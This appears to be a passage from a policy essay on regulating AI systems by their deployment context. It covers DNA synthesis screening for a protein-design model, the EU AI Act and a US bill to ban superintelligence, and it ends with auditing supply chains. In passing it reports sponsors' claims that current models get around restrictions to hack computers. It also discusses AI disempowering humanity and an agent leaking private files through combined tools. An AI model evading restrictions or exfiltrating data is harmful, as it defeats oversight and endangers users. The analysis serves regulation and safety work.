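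To offer a conditional guarantee, the company could send its designs only to named synthesis firms that screen their orders. These firms check what each order contains and who the customer is before making any DNA. Screening is a control on the consumer, so it also applies to orders designed with another model or without AI. The company would have to send each design straight to the firm, because a customer who received the design could take it to a firm that doesn't screen.

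A developer can't yet rely on the law to ensure that every synthesis firm in the world screens. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily followed a common screening protocol since 2009. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework tied research funding to buying from firms that screen, but a May 2025 executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace it. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory as part of its Biotech Act. The detergent company would therefore have to name the firms it relies on and check their procedures.

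The company could demonstrate a limit on the whole deployed system by making the enzymes in its own laboratory. Customers would receive a tested enzyme and never see its sequence. The regulator could then inspect the model, the equipment and the staff who approve each batch. This is much more expensive than selling access to a model, and it would prevent customers from improving the designs themselves.

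Three later events could leave these demonstrations without force:

| Demonstration | Company releases the model's weights | Customer resells access | Customer connects an automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on output form | Doesn't cover the copies | Holds | Holds |
| Differential privacy in training | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Cap on the number of answers | Doesn't cover the copies | Holds if the cap counts all accounts together | Holds |
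| Guarantee with named synthesis firms | Doesn't cover the copies | Holds if designs still go only to those firms | Void if the laboratory makes its own DNA |
| Limit on the whole system | Doesn't cover the copies | Holds if customers still get only tested enzymes | Void, because the laboratory needs the sequences |

Releasing the weights lets anyone run the model without the company's filter, cap or choice of synthesis firm. A differential privacy guarantee still applies after release because it doesn't depend on what recipients do with the weights.

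The company can't recall weights after releasing them, so a regulator that relied on any of the other demonstrations would have to treat release as a separate decision. A new integration is easier to reverse, but the company may not hear about it. Under the guarantee with named firms, the company could require customers to tell it before they connect new equipment. The company could keep to the limit on output form without such a rule, even if the laboratory started making the strings it received without anyone checking them.

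### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already requires some developers to describe the context in which their systems will operate. Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. A system's *intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use.

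Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must assess the risks of using the system as intended and of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. A provider must therefore consider any system that is likely to consume its output, even if the instructions don't mention it.

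The instructions for use must cover how accurate the system is, which circumstances could create risks and how people should oversee it. Deployers must follow them and monitor the system. Together these duties resemble an assume-guarantee contract, except that a deployer who breaks an assumption may also be breaking the law.

Under the Act, a customer also takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's developer must supply the information the employer needs to comply. But the developer does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of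 service could be enough, and the employer could then lack the evidence it needs.

A modification counts as substantial if the original assessment didn't cover it and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Providers can therefore have some planned changes assessed at the start. A hospital system approved for three named patient databases wouldn't necessarily need a new assessment when a customer switches from one to another.

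Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties that don't depend on a named use. They must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, a number the provider can calculate without knowing who its customers are.

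The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. The date moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

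The AI Act would treat Miotti's two examples very differently. The cancer network would normally count as part of a medical device, so its provider would have to document its purpose, accuracy and oversight in detail. AlphaFold would probably escape most of the Act, because designing or analysing proteins isn't listed as a high-risk use and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The detergent company's model isn't only for research, but it would probably escape the high-risk duties too. These gaps are reasonable if the main concern is patients and job applicants, but they mean that screening by synthesis firms matters more for such models than anything in the Act does.

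### Capabilities in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The US bill bases its main prohibition on what an AI can do, wherever it runs. Its sponsors announced it on 3 September 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and presented it on 23 September. They defined superintelligence slightly differently in their two summaries. The first included any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the later definition, which covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

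The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" would exempt a system that is only as good as people. The words about easy modification covered a model that falls short of the threshold in its developer's tests but crosses it after a customer adds tools or further training. Without those words, a regulator might have to decide whether the customer's version is a new system.

Both definitions have an alternative test of whether an AI is capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the ability to "plan and execute" such an act. A model on an isolated computer might be able to plan it, but would need tools, money or people willing to follow its orders to execute it. So even this test depends partly on the consumers of the model's output, unless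 the regulator assumes the most helpful consumers possible.

The sponsors also describe their rule on weapons in two ways. In the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons. On a press call reported by Common Dreams, he mentioned a ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. The detergent company could obey a ban on use by designing only enzymes, but to satisfy a ban on the capacity, it would have to show that nobody could get a harmful design out of its model. That is much harder when the model is good at designing proteins in general.

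The proposed federal department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A developer could try to remove a model's ability to attack computers altogether. But to keep the model useful for legitimate security tests, somebody would have to supply a list of permitted targets enforced outside the model, which Anthropic's tests lacked.

Under the bill, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, once the department had written its rules. The department could approve either a model in general or a system with named tools and customers.

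### Bans that come too late or too early

A ban that covers only AI able to disempower humanity is hard to enforce in time. No regulator could safely test for the full ability, and if a system demonstrated it outside a test, there might be no working regulator left to respond. Developers also keep finding new abilities long after testing, as Miotti remarks, so a system could have the banned ability before anyone knows. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that governments should decide in advance which systems are too risky to develop, partly because a system may change in new contexts until the original safety tests are no longer relevant.

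A rule that applies earlier needs warning signs that regulators can observe, such as the ability to automate AI research, but a rule based on them also covers systems that would never have caused a catastrophe. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release supports this reading, saying that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. The sponsors cite these abilities as the reason to act now, but Reason argues that the bill would punish today's AI for what later AI might do.

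Both points can be right, because moving a threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Information about how an AI is deployed could reduce both kinds of error. An AI that automates research on an isolated computer, where people approve every experiment, is less worrying than the same AI with a lot of computing power and no supervision. But a regulator can use that difference only if the developer can show which setup it is running and can't switch to the other without the regulator knowing.

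The Future of Life Institute has proposed a simpler scale, which counts how many of three traits a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold scores one, for being better than any person at its narrow task, which puts it in Risk Tier 1. A regulator could apply this scale quickly, but a developer would still have to say first what counts as part of the system, because an autonomous, general-purpose agent that used AlphaFold as a tool might have all three traits.

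### Whether anyone can specify the context

A company that sells a general-purpose model can't list everything its customers will do with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to rules based on how a model is used, partly because of their cost. Even if customers bear that cost at first, they may use fewer models as a result, which would hurt developers too. The Carnegie Endowment doesn't favour rules based on single models either, since powerful systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. It prefers rules that apply to large developers as companies. An inspector could then examine how a company tests its models, handles incidents and protects its weights, without having to predict every use.

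Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, starts from a similar problem but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Because nobody yet understands well how a model's capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control, it proposes concentrating on the deployment context, the *affordances* (what the system's surroundings let it do) and the permissions, all of which lie outside the model. A reviewer would ask whether the setting is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread through connected systems.

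Under this approach, a regulator could approve an AI for a named deployment and require a new review when the systems that use its output change. Critics can reply that there are too many deployments to manage. If customers can choose from 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Checking each tool separately isn't enough, because two tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, an agent with one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages can leak the files.

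A regulator could reduce the number of reviews by approving limits on a system's authority instead of lists of tools. For example, it could approve a programming assistant for any project in which a person reviews every change before release. A customer could then add documentation search tools without further approval, but would need a new review before letting the assistant publish code by itself. The EU AI Act treats planned changes in a similar way. However, somebody has to notice when a customer exceeds the limits, and the customer has little reason to report it.

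Approving named deployments looks feasible where the AI has a lot of authority and the operator already knows what is connected to it, as in a bank, a power station or a laboratory. It is much less realistic for a public chat window or a model that any programmer can connect to anything. For these products, the developer can offer evidence about the model's capabilities and the limits on the company's own tools, but can't list the systems that will consume the model's output. Regulating the company helps with such products, but it wouldn't reach an outsider who runs released weights on a rented computer.

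A regulator could also combine these approaches by requiring a company to test every new model for dangerous capabilities, then allowing the riskier ones only in named deployments. The detergent company's model might pass the tests easily if it could design only enzymes similar to those already on the market. If it could design proteins of any kind, the regulator could require that its designs go straight to a synthesis firm that screens its orders.

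### Auditing the whole chain

The result can be unsafe even when every company in a chain does what it promised. The detergent company may rely on the synthesis firm to check orders, while the synthesis firm treats orders from the detergent company as already checked. An auditor who visited only one of them would find nothing wrong in its records. Someone would have to examine the companies together to answer Apollo Research's question about failures that spread through connected systems, or to look for dangerous interactions as *Safety Cases* requires.

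In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Aspen Hopkins, Sarah Cen and colleagues represent an AI supply chain as a network with arrows from each supplier to its customers. They found that explanations of a model's decisions can become misleading as they pass from one company to the next, and that a base model developer's choices affect the products others build on the model. An auditor therefore can't rely on documents that have passed through several companies, and may have to ask the first developer directly.

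An auditor could also test the whole chain. The synthesis firm could agree to treat one harmless sequence as dangerous, and the auditor would then submit it through the detergent company's ordinary ordering system to see whether anyone stopped it. If the order went through, the auditor could use the records to find which company had assumed that another was checking. A successful test would cover only the route the order took, so the auditor would need to repeat it for each synthesis firm, and again whenever one of the companies changed how it handles orders. The companies would have to tell the auditor about those changes, even those their engineers consider too small to matter.
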